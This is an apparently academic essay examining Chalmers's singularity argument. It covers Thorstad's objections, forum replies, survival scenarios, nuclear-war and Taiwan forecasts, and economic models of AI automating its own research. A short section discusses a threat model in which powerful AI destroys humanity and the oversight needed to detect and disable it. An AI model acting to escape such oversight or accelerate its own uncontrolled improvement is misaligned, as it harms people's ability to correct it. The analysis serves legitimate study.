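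Lehrer described a person with a pathological aversion to red sweets, who would take one if he chose to but cannot bring himself to choose it. It seems wrong to say he can take one. An AI+ system whose designers had made it incapable of wanting a successor would be in a similar position. Its aversion counts as a defeater under the test, as it does for Chalmers, but one could reasonably say instead that the system is unable to build a successor. Kearl and Wallace argue that even the best recent conditional accounts of ability face counterexamples, so a more careful conditional is unlikely to settle all such cases.

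### Thorstad's five reasons

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most detailed case that the premises are at fault in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but doubts that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until they were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. The claim he doubts is more demanding than Chalmers's, which allows decades for the step from AI+ to AI++ and does not require the percentage growth rate to rise. But slow growth would take too long even for Chalmers's claim. Thorstad calculates that at 2% a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years. A hundredfold increase would take about 230.

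**The burden of evidence.** Thorstad begins with the principle that extraordinary claims, meaning those with a low prior probability, require extraordinary evidence. The test does not apply to this principle, because the principle is not an obstacle to building anything. If he is right, the amplification premise lacks support, but it could still be true. The principle is still relevant to the "absent defeaters" clause. A proponent must show that growth would continue in peacetime, even though the clause excuses her from showing that there will be no war.

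Thorstad thinks Chalmers has not shown this, because he supports the proportionality thesis with little more than the example of Turing and the computer. The example comes from the beginning of computing, before researchers had made the easy discoveries. It also conflates intelligence with skill at design. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but did not design a computer. It is also not obvious that the machines Turing designed could design anything themselves, which the next step in the series would require.

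Thorstad argues that ideas become harder to find, like fish in a pond that nobody restocks. The easy ones go first, and each later catch takes longer. For every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending, American regulators approved over forty new drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Chip makers kept to Moore's law from 1971 to 2014, but the productivity of their research fell eighteen-fold, so each doubling took far more labour and money.

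An eighteen-fold increase in effort over 43 years is about 7% a year. The industry paid for it and the doublings continued, so someone who counts a steadily growing budget as a favourable circumstance could say that the capacity was there throughout. With a fixed budget, progress would have slowed. This is the same problem as in the nineteenth generation example, but with real figures.

Thorstad argues that the fishing-out effect comes from the problem, not the people working on it, so replacing human researchers with AI systems would not remove it. That seems right, but better designers can still find more improvements. If each generation of designers is 10% better, their ability outpaces the difficulty when the next improvement is 5% harder to find, but not when it is 20% harder. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes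 economic conditions under which automated research would outweigh the increasing difficulty. If the difficulty would still be greater with every resource that a willing world could supply, the proportionality thesis is false, and no defeater is involved.

An algorithm has many components, and some may resist improvement and become bottlenecks. Thorstad, following the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, points out that speeding up nine-tenths of a process but not the rest makes the whole at most ten times faster. For example, if only 90 hours of a 100-hour job can be sped up, making that part a hundred times faster cuts the job to 10.9 hours. The job would still take 10 hours even if that part took no time at all.

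This limits speed. Chalmers assumes that a system that merely runs faster is no more intelligent, so a tenfold limit on speed is not a tenfold limit on intelligence. A speed limit still matters because it affects how long each generation takes. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can reach infinity in finite time only if it compounds infinitely often in that time, for example because generations keep getting shorter. He expects any period of faster-than-exponential progress to end when generations can get no shorter. Chalmers's argument does not need infinite growth, but it does need superintelligence to arrive within decades. At 10% per generation, that takes forty-nine generations. If each lasts a year, the deadline is met. If each needs a new chip plant that takes three years to build, the series lasts 147 years, and the amplification premise is false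 with Chalmers's deadline, even though superintelligence would eventually arrive.

Whether such a plant is a defeater depends on why it takes three years to build. If it physically can't be built any faster, even motivated builders in good circumstances will miss the deadline, so the premise is false. If two of those years are spent waiting for permits that a government could waive, the permits look like a defeater. Thorstad's list of slow processes includes mining materials, building plants and generating power, and most of these could involve both kinds of delay.

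**Physical constraints.** Thorstad groups two kinds of constraint under this heading. Chip makers are running short of energy and capital, because denser circuits draw more power and overheat, and a new plant costs billions of dollars. They are also running into the laws of physics, because the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and quantum effects begin to interfere at that size. The test separates these fairly well. More investors might pay for another plant, but even the most favourable circumstances would not change quantum mechanics. Still, a physical limit on transistors makes the premise false only if it takes effect before AI++ is reached and no other route to AI++ is possible, including different hardware and better algorithms.

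**Intelligence may grow more slowly than its inputs.** Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. He adds that the number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, from 3,500 to 114 billion, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. If intelligence lags behind hardware in this way, hardware would have to grow faster than exponentially for intelligence to grow exponentially.

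No change in motivation would alter this relationship, so if it is an obstacle, it is a structural one. But it is weaker evidence against the proportionality thesis than it looks, for two reasons. First, chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which every extra 400 points multiplies the stronger player's expected odds by about ten. A linear gain in Elo is an exponential gain in odds, so progress looks slow partly because of the scale. Second, the thesis is about how design ability rises with intelligence, not how intelligence rises with the number of transistors. If more intelligent designers find better algorithms, they may not need 33 million times the hardware.

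### Replies to Thorstad

Harris (2024), in *Summary*, presented the paper to readers of an effective altruism forum, and several objected in the comments. Jaime Sevilla argued that standard economic models predict ever-accelerating growth even with strongly diminishing returns to research, provided that AI can do most useful work and that output can pay for more AI workers. Thorstad replied that he had never called diminishing returns decisive. He said a proponent can always overcome them by assuming faster growth elsewhere, but then needs a strong argument for that assumption. He also said his paper was about a technological singularity, not an economic one. Matthew Barnett, another commenter, saw little difference, since economists generally regard technology as the main source of long-run growth.

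The commenter RobertM objected that the argument from bottlenecks would also imply that machines could not become superhuman at chess and Go, even though they have done so. Another commenter, calebp, said that the supposed bottlenecks are not independent. Researchers who run short of data can write algorithms that need less of it, or use computing power to generate more. That is a good reply to the claim that a single slow component would halt everything, but it does not affect the arithmetic about nine-tenths of a process, which assumes that the remaining tenth cannot be bypassed.

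RobertM also asked what evidence would persuade Thorstad, short of an intelligence explosion beginning. The question is fair, because a sceptic who demands extraordinary evidence without saying what would qualify is hard to refute, as is a proponent who can blame any failure on a defeater. Thorstad gives some indication of what would qualify when he invites proponents to supply measures of intelligence that show consistent exponential growth.

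The fullest reply is a paper that Kirk-Giannini and Davidson announced on the same forum in *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025). They develop a mathematical model of when strong growth would occur. They also distinguish a strong singularity hypothesis from a weak one, and argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety and much easier to defend. Similarly, according to the abstract of the talk *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but self-improvement could still quickly change what AI systems can do. But defending a weaker hypothesis does not rescue Chalmers's third premise. If a burst of progress ended well short of AI++, the premise would still be false, even if the burst were alarming.

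In one exchange about the paper, a reader doubted that a second copy of an AI researcher would add as much to the builders' capacity as the first, because identical copies share the same blind spots. Kirk-Giannini replied that a laboratory hiring more people draws on a limited pool, so each new engineer is on average less able, whereas every copy of a talented researcher is as good as the original. The reader accepted this for a few copies but expected a company staffed entirely by copies to suffer from groupthink. If the reader is right, buying more computers would not fully make up for the shortage of good ideas, and fewer of Thorstad's obstacles would be mere shortages.

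### Bans as failures of a premise

One can avoid the sorting problem by leaving out the clause. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, examine an argument that AI will destroy humanity. Its first premise is that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and its second is that if they do, they will destroy humanity. The authors describe four "survival stories", each of which makes one premise false:

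- Technical plateau: scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI does not destroy humanity, because its goals prevent it from doing so.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable systems that have the goal of destroying humanity.

The first premise of Cappelen and colleagues' argument is a prediction with no exceptions, so either a technical plateau or a cultural plateau would make it false. For Chalmers, a scientific barrier would be a structural obstacle and would refute his argument, but a ban would be a motivational defeater and would leave it intact. Cappelen and colleagues' premise also requires less than AI++, since by "extremely powerful" they mean capable of threatening human survival, and they allow a few thousand years.

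Their scheme is simpler, but its four stories do not cover every way the first premise could fail. A nuclear war that ended AI research without killing everyone would make the premise false, and so would a permanent collapse in funding, but neither is a scientific barrier or a ban. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say only that the four stories are the main paths to survival, and they treat nuclear war as a separate threat that humanity would also have to survive.

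The choice between the two schemes does not change how likely any outcome is. A reader might give a 20% chance that some structural obstacle rules out AI++ and, if none does, a 50% chance that a permanent ban prevents it. She would then give Chalmers's hedged conclusion an 80% chance of being true and the plain prediction that there will be AI++ a 40% chance. By Chalmers's standards she accepts the argument, but if Cappelen and colleagues had written their first premise about AI++, she would think it more likely false than true.

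Whether an objection counts as a defeater or as a challenge to a premise affects who has to argue for what. Chalmers says that opponents of the claim that there will be an explosion must specify where the case fails, and that proponents must argue that there will be no obstacles or defeaters. This divides the burden of argument evenly, but it applies to the unhedged claim. Someone who defends only the conclusion hedged with "absent defeaters" does not have to argue about bans or wars. If she also relabels declining research productivity as a shortage of researchers, she no longer has to answer Thorstad, although nothing about the research has changed. The blurry line between defeaters and false premises matters most here, and this is the best reason to fix the standard of favourable circumstances in advance.

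Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne place the burden on people who doubt the risk. They say that stories of survival may be just as speculative as stories of destruction, and that sceptics should have to defend a survival story. They cite recent progress and the talent and money going into AI as evidence against a technical plateau. They think people might use AI accidents to bring about a ban, but argue that the whole world would have to agree to it while each country and company still wanted the benefits of advanced AI.

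These are serious challenges, but a sceptic does not have to be confident that either plateau will occur. If she gives each of the two a 30% chance and treats them as independent, the chance that at least one occurs is 51%.

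## Nuclear war and other disasters

Chalmers's example of a defeater is a nuclear war that sets back technological capacity enormously. Such a war is easier to classify than declining research productivity because nobody would mistake it for a discovery about the limits of intelligence. It is harder to determine how long the damage would last. A war might kill everyone, leave survivors who never rebuild an advanced industry, or delay progress by a few decades. Only the first two outcomes would permanently rule out an intelligence explosion.

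*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines civilisational collapse as a large and persistent decline in the capacities that sustain the present global civilisation, including its technology and institutions. This differs from extinction because societies can lose most of these capacities while many people remain alive. The paper also distinguishes how long a collapse lasts from whether people can recover from it, since a collapse could last for centuries and still be recoverable. Both duration and recoverability matter for Chalmers's argument because his premises have deadlines.

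### What a delay does to the prediction

Chalmers gives no exact end to his window of centuries, but his timetable for brain emulation runs to about 2300, which can serve as a deadline for human-level AI. If a war delayed AI by fifty years, from 2060 to 2110, the premise would still come true with 190 years to spare. A forecast of AI for 2035 has no such margin, so the same war would make it wrong even if everything the forecaster believed about AI was right.

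How large a setback the prediction can survive depends on how long AI would have taken without a war. If AI is difficult enough that it would have arrived in 2280, a fifty-year setback moves it to 2330, past the deadline, and defeats the prediction. If AI is fairly easy, the same war would delay it but not past the deadline.

Prinz takes the time frame to mean that nobody alive today will see AI++ unless people find ways to extend life dramatically. That reading is pessimistic, because "within centuries" is only an outer limit. The argument's long time frame allows for recovery from a setback, but if AI++ is that far off, there is also more time for a war or other disaster from which nobody recovers.

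### Estimates of the chance of nuclear war

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024) reports the largest systematic survey of experts on the risk of nuclear war. Williams, Karger and colleagues asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate forecasts, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. Participants completed two surveys a month apart, the first on how a war might start and the second on policies that might prevent one. The median participant spent nine hours on them and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation.

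The median expert gave a probability of 5%, the median superforecaster 1%, and a sample of the American public 10%. The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, an announcement for a seminar on an article version of the study, gives the same medians for experts and superforecasters. The median participant thought that violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk. The median expert thought that six policies together, including a crisis communications network for nuclear-armed states, would halve it.

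According to *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk*, assessments of the likelihood of nuclear war are largely intuitive and range from zero to certainty. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes a pilot study that compared forecasters with subject experts, partly to get some sense of the uncertainty from how much they disagreed.

Williams and colleagues also cite a 2022 forecasting tournament that gives another reason for caution. Its median superforecaster gave a 1.8% chance that nuclear weapons would reduce the human population by at least 10% by 2050. That would mean around 800 million deaths, eighty times the threshold in the later survey, yet the superforecasters in that survey gave only a 1% chance of the smaller catastrophe by 2045. The two groups were not the same, and the tournament began a few months after Russia invaded Ukraine, but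 the five extra years hardly explain why the much worse event got the higher probability.

The singularity argument depends on whether a disaster would slow AI development, which neither threshold measures. Ten million deaths is a little over 0.1% of humanity. The Second World War killed about 80 million people, and engineers built some of the first electronic computers during it. A war could therefore count as a nuclear catastrophe in the survey without slowing AI development much, and military spending might even speed it up.

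The loss of a tenth of humanity is a better indicator of lasting damage. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of such a loss by 2100 at 4%, and the median expert, from a group of only twelve, put it at 8%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* explains that the tournament also asked about extinction through nuclear war. But the outcome between these two, in which most people survive and advanced industry does not return for centuries, needs its own estimate. If the chance of a great nuclear war were 5%, a figure that comes from a survey, and we assume purely for illustration that one such war in ten would lead to that outcome, the chance of a lasting loss would be 0.5%.

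### Whether industrial civilisation would recover

Ladish (2020), in *Update on civilizational collapse research*, thinks that several scenarios each have more than a 1% chance of causing a collapse within the next century, with the loss of key technologies and a large fall in population. But he expects such a collapse to be temporary, with full recovery taking between a few decades and a couple of hundred years. A delay of a few decades would hardly affect Chalmers's prediction. A delay of 200 years would move the arrival of AI from 2060 to 2260, just inside the deadline, or from 2150 to 2350, half a century after it.

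How long recovery takes depends on how far society falls. Jehn (2024) divides recovery into three transitions: from hunting and gathering to early farming or herding, then to a pre-industrial society, and then to an industrial one. He stresses that his estimates of how long each would take are very rough. Survivors who kept farming, writing and some government would have only the last transition to repeat. They would then need considerably more technological development to resume work on AI, since a society that can build steam engines still cannot make computer chips.

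There is some reason to worry that survivors might not industrialise again. Industrialisation began in Britain, which had plentiful coal that was easy to mine, and people have since burnt much of the most accessible fuel. Industrialisation may also be rare, since it arguably happened independently only once. But the single case is weak evidence, because British methods spread before other societies had much time to industrialise by themselves. Survivors would also have advantages that eighteenth-century inventors lacked, such as books, scrap metal and the knowledge that industrialisation is possible.

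*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) models a cycle of collapse and recovery whose parameters include a recovery fraction and a recovery delay. The paper's main practical point is that people can improve both in advance, for example by leaving "recovery kits" of essential knowledge or by preserving biological resources in vaults. But survivors might not know these stores existed, or might need a long time to understand their contents. Ladish also thinks archives would help, but less than action by states, because individuals lack the resources and infrastructure to rebuild.

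No global industrial civilisation has ever collapsed, so none of this research can draw on a past case. Ladish's expectation of recovery seems reasonable if a war leaves some states intact, but it is much less secure if none survive.

### A war over Taiwan

A much smaller disaster could interrupt the supply of chips on which AI developers depend. One company, TSMC, makes more than 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, according to *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (Klingler-Vidra 2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* puts Taiwan's share of all semiconductor manufacturing at 68%. This concentration may ease a little. Semafor reports that TSMC's Arizona plant is already producing chips, and that the company plans to open another there sooner than expected and to make more advanced chips in Japan than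 it first intended.

The median expert in the survey by Williams and colleagues gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030. This is five times the median probability for a nuclear catastrophe over a much longer period. The median expert also thought that an invasion would roughly double the chance of such a catastrophe.

Estimates of how long it would take to replace Taiwan's chip output vary, partly because they measure different things. IntelliNews' *A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cripple the global semiconductor supply chain* says that one advanced plant can cost more than $20 billion and take three to five years to become operational, if skilled workers, materials and equipment are available. Reproducing the whole industry would take much longer. The Stimson Center expects the United States to need decades to develop a cluster of firms and a skilled workforce like Taiwan's.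 Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan to up defense spending and develop Iron Dome-inspired missile protection* cites an estimate of at least twenty years before the United States no longer depends on Taiwan and China for chips.

Advanced chip production could restart before anyone had matched Taiwan, because Samsung also has much of the expertise and TSMC has plants abroad. Wartime governments might waive permits and pay for faster construction, but Taiwanese engineers and foreign suppliers might be out of reach, and there would be less money to spend. The Casimir Pulaski Foundation's *180 Kilometers That Shape the Global Economy* cites a Bloomberg estimate that a large war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, nearly 10% of world output. It also notes that TSMC had delays and cost overruns in Arizona even in peacetime. A fair guess is that advanced production would be interrupted for several years,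 and that advanced chips would then be scarce for a decade or two.

AI would probably lose less time than the chip industry, because laboratories would still have the chips they had already installed and researchers could keep looking for better algorithms. In 2010 Chalmers thought that software was the biggest bottleneck on the path to AI. If so, a hardware shortage would delay AI relatively little. Hardware matters more to the AI industry now. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* reports that TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, says a shortage of chips, not power, is holding back new AI data centres. But even a thirty-year delay would be small compared with a window of centuries, so a Taiwan war could ruin a forecast for 2035 without affecting Chalmers's first premise.

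### Prinz's argument that a catastrophe is predictable

Prinz's case for a predictable catastrophe builds on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument. If a singularity has probably happened already, the superintelligent beings it produced would run many simulations of beings like us. Simulated beings would then outnumber unsimulated ones, so we would probably be simulated too. Our creators would end the simulation before we became a threat to them.

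If this is right, the more likely singularities are in general, the less likely ours is. This is consistent because our creators' singularity would have happened outside the simulation.

The claim that there are many simulations needs more support than a likely singularity can give it. As Harris points out in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, Bostrom concludes only that at least one of three things is true: humanity is very likely to die out before it reaches a "posthuman" stage, posthuman civilisations hardly ever run simulations of their ancestors, or we are almost certainly simulated. A likely singularity counts against the first possibility but not the second. Bostrom has put the chance that we are simulated at about 20%, and Chalmers put it at about 25% in 2022. At 25%, even if the creators of any simulation were certain to end it in time, the risk of this catastrophe would be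 one in four. Prinz could reply that someone who already thinks singularities likely should give a higher figure. In *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, however, Godfrey-Smith (2023) does not take the possibility that we are simulated seriously at all.

Chalmers is somewhat sympathetic to Bostrom's reasoning, but he doubts that our creators would need to destroy us. He expects superintelligent beings to run millions of simulated universes at once, leave them unattended, and gather statistics at the end. The simulations they observe are the most dangerous to them, because something harmful might leak out. They could probably devise safeguards for the unobserved ones.

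This weakens Prinz's reason for expecting a shutdown just as AI++ approaches. But Chalmers claims too much when he adds that our future would then be unthreatened. A simulation run for its final statistics has to end, and its creators might have chosen to stop it before AI++ merely to save computing power.

The ordinary catastrophes Prinz mentions are the more plausible part of his case, but the available forecasts do not show that human self-destruction is predictable. Forecasters gave even a nuclear war that killed a tenth of humanity only a single-digit percentage chance of happening this century. Disease and environmental damage would add to the total risk, as would the centuries after 2100, but most such disasters would leave survivors.

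Chalmers's reply that the limited conclusion is enough holds up logically. It also means he would have nothing to retract if Prinz's prediction came true.

### Disasters and the three questions

An asteroid that ended AI research would be a defeater rather than a false premise on any account. A war over chip factories is a less clear case. Under Strevens's defence of hedged claims, a normal part of a mechanism cannot count as interference with it. If states fought over Taiwan because they expected its chips to determine who led in AI, the war would be a result of the process that the argument describes. So would a disaster caused by AI systems. Chalmers's definition still counts both the war and the disaster as defeaters. But if progress towards AI++ regularly provoked such wars, calling each one an unfavourable circumstance would be misleading.

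Most disasters are easy to identify without knowing what happened to AI, although the shutdown of a simulation would leave nobody inside to identify it. It is harder to decide how severe a disaster must be to count as a defeater. A death toll is a poor standard, because a blockade of Taiwan might kill few people and still stop most advanced chip production. It would be better to agree in advance on a measure of lost capacity, such as how many years world output of advanced chips stays below half its pre-disaster level.

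Extinction or an unrecoverable collapse would prevent superintelligence, while other disasters would only delay it. A defender of the argument can fairly ask to extend the deadline by the length of the delay, but no further. If a war delayed progress by fifty years and human-level AI had still not arrived by 2350, the war would not explain its absence.

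## Limits on compute, energy and money

Chalmers includes resource shortages in his list of situational defeaters. He thinks there will be enough energy for many generations of AI+, but he gives no figures. Whether the energy would last long enough depends on how fast power use grows from one generation to the next.

The earlier example started with a generation that needs one gigawatt and assumed that power use rises tenfold for each 10% gain in intelligence. If power use rises by only 10% with each generation, the forty-ninth generation, which passes a hundred times human intelligence, needs about 97 gigawatts. That is roughly 3% of the electricity the world now generates, so energy would be no obstacle. If power use doubles with each generation, the thirteenth needs more electricity than the world now generates. Twelve generations may count as many, but the twelfth is only about three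 times as intelligent as a human, far short of a hundred times.

Even if AI+ systems found new sources of energy, someone would have to build the power stations and the chips that use the power. Recent work by economists focuses on the period before anyone has built much, when AI systems can already do research but have to share the existing chips.

### Research labour and experiments

AI research needs thinking, which people or AI systems can supply, and computing power, or compute, for running experiments. Suppose AI systems supply as much thinking as anyone could want while the stock of chips stays fixed. If better programs alone still make progress accelerate without limit, economists call the result a software-only intelligence explosion.

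Whether this could happen depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Extra bakers are of little use in a bakery with one oven, so bakers and ovens are complements, with an elasticity below one. If a farmer can harvest the same field with more workers or more machines, workers and machines are substitutes, with an elasticity above one.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula to combine research compute K and labour L into a single research input F:

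F = [γK^r + (1 − γ)L^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

σ is the elasticity of substitution and γ is the weight on compute. If the weights are equal and K and L both start at 1, F also starts at 1. If σ is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in labour raises F to 1.98, and no amount of labour can raise it above 2. If σ is 2, a hundredfold increase in labour raises F to about 30, a ten-thousandfold increase raises it to about 2,550, and F has no upper limit.

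The ceiling can be high, however. With an elasticity of 0.9, unlimited labour could raise F up to 512-fold, although a hundredfold increase in labour would raise it only about 7.5-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, reducing the weight on compute to one-tenth raises the ceiling from 2 to 10. Research could therefore speed up a good deal before a shortage of compute stopped the acceleration.

More research input also has to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the quality of algorithms, A, improves at a rate proportional to A^φ × F^λ, where F is research input. If φ is below one, each proportional improvement is harder to find than the last. λ is at most one, to account for researchers duplicating each other's work.

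Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the simplest version of the feedback loop, in which better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who then find better algorithms. Researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, which weakens this loop. If λ, the exponent on research input F, is one half, a hundredfold increase in F speeds up progress only tenfold.

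Suppose φ is 0.3 and λ is 0.8. If compute and labour are substitutes, an explosion requires φ + λ to exceed one, and the sum here is 1.1. If the elasticity is exactly one and the weights are equal, only half of λ counts, so the sum is 0.7 and progress slows down. If compute and labour are complements, λ drops out and φ alone must exceed one. But if φ did exceed one, human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

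### What the laboratories' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu estimate the elasticity from how AI companies responded to prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers between 2014 and 2024. If compute can easily replace researchers, companies should have moved heavily towards compute. They used 27 observations, each for one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Whitfill and Wu took staff numbers from a business database, and wages from financial statements, job postings and salary websites. They took compute prices from the rental rates of the chips each company was probably using.

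The baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, so when researchers' pay rises by 10% relative to the price of compute, companies use about 28% more compute per researcher. With substitution this easy, a fixed stock of chips would not rule out an intelligence explosion.

Their alternative estimate replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models. Each such experiment needs more compute as those models grow, so Whitfill and Wu divide research compute by training compute. This gives an estimated elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

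The estimates disagree because, relative to pay, a unit of compute became cheaper while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive. Over the same years, wages fell as a share of the companies' research spending. If the price of compute is measured per unit, the companies spent a growing share on it as it got cheaper, which means they were substituting it for labor. If it is measured per near-frontier experiment, they spent a growing share on it even as it got more expensive, so they apparently could not do without it.

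The data are too weak to show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the alternative estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later analysis of OpenAI's 2024 spending, in which experiments took 90% of research and development compute and final training runs took 10%, a ratio of nine to one rather than the one to three that Whitfill and Wu assumed. The error would be harmless if it were the same every year, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was.

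The baseline estimate also has problems. It falls to 0.89, just inside the range for complements, when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently, although they describe their results as qualitatively similar in every test. They also point out that controlling for training compute should not change the estimate if the baseline model is correct, but doing so changes the estimate completely.

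*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on compute mixed. The limited data suggest that a software-only explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow, but it is unclear whether they do. Better researchers may also need less compute to test an idea. If they can predict how a full-sized model will behave from an experiment a thousandth of the size, the same chips allow a thousand times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu treat this skill as fixed. If AI systems kept getting better at it, the number of useful experiments they could run would keep rising without more chips.

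### Whether the feedback is strong enough now

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already speeds up AI research enough for progress to accelerate by itself, with no growth in the number of researchers or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places AI models on a single scale. Their test can be worked through in three steps:

1. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so a given percentage increase in effort buys about the same percentage increase in efficiency.
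2. An increase in efficiency by a factor of about 2.7 adds around 6.5 points to the index.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must increase research effort by at least the same factor of 2.7, which works out at about 15% per point.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025 it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be strengthening.

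By this calculation the loop has a little over half the strength required to reach the threshold, and the staff would have had to become roughly ten times as productive to get there. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. The figure also concerns engineers' work, and labour is only one input to research.

But the threshold is as uncertain as the measurement. The assumption that algorithmic efficiency triples each year comes from a 2024 study of how models are first trained. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and the loop would already be self-sustaining. Their conclusion is a reasonable reading of the data, but changing this one disputed number could reverse it.

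The laboratories' own reports all show AI doing more of the research, though they measure different things. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also compared decisions about AI research, and found that Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, since it cannot exceed 100%.

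These figures are all self-reported, and none measures how much faster research is going. More code does not necessarily mean more progress, and a company may use more compute for coding because it expects a benefit that has not yet appeared. Anthropic has also sorted its model research into 378 categories of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each one. It publishes only the totals, so outsiders cannot check the ratings. In a survey of technical workers by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, respondents estimated their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times, well below the figure from Anthropic's staff.

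Even if the loop passed the threshold, it might not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues describe growth spurts, which end once AI has improved the parts of the process it is good at improving. For example, if a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, research can at most double its speed.

Some algorithmic improvements also help only in very large training runs. As an extreme case, Cunningham and colleagues consider a model in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality and training compute. With 10 units of compute, raising algorithmic quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further has no effect until compute increases too. A company could therefore run all the experiments it needed and still lack enough compute for training.

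### Models that favour an explosion

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. It finds that software has probably improved faster. If so, AI systems that fully automate AI development could create dramatically better ones within months on the same chips. However, the paper measures research effort by the number of human researchers. Those researchers also had more compute every year, so some of the progress credited to them may have come from the extra experiments they could run.

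In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to models in which enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Such models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much work it gets from each unit of compute on those tasks.

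An intelligence explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the speed of research. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks and all the human researchers move to the rest. If no task can make up for a shortfall in another, research can go at most ten times as fast, the same limit that Thorstad's bottleneck argument gives. With Tadepalli's preferred elasticity of substitution between tasks, 0.61, the limit is about 370 times. If only capability improves, AI systems can do more kinds of work but must spread the same compute over all of them.

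Tadepalli estimates capability using METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI model completes half the time. He combines this with the spread of task lengths in METR's test and finds that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The method assumes that AI can do every task below a certain length and none above it, and that METR's 96 timed tasks resemble the work in an AI laboratory. He estimates efficiency mainly from the rate of decline in the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a set of science questions.

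In Tadepalli's central estimate, capability improves about 3.5 times as fast as an explosion requires, and efficiency only 1.07 times as fast. He then draws the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and an explosion occurs in 49% of the draws. He says the 49% is not a probability, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence. The rate of efficiency progress affects the result most. An explosion occurs in none of the draws in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of those in the fifth with the fastest.

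These results do not resolve Whitfill and Wu's objection, because Tadepalli's model includes only the compute that runs the AI researchers and leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training. If Whitfill and Wu's alternative estimate is right, many of the draws that explode in his model would stall for lack of experiments. The other studies of returns to software research that he collects for comparison are also inconclusive, because an explosion requires a return above one and their central estimates range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models.

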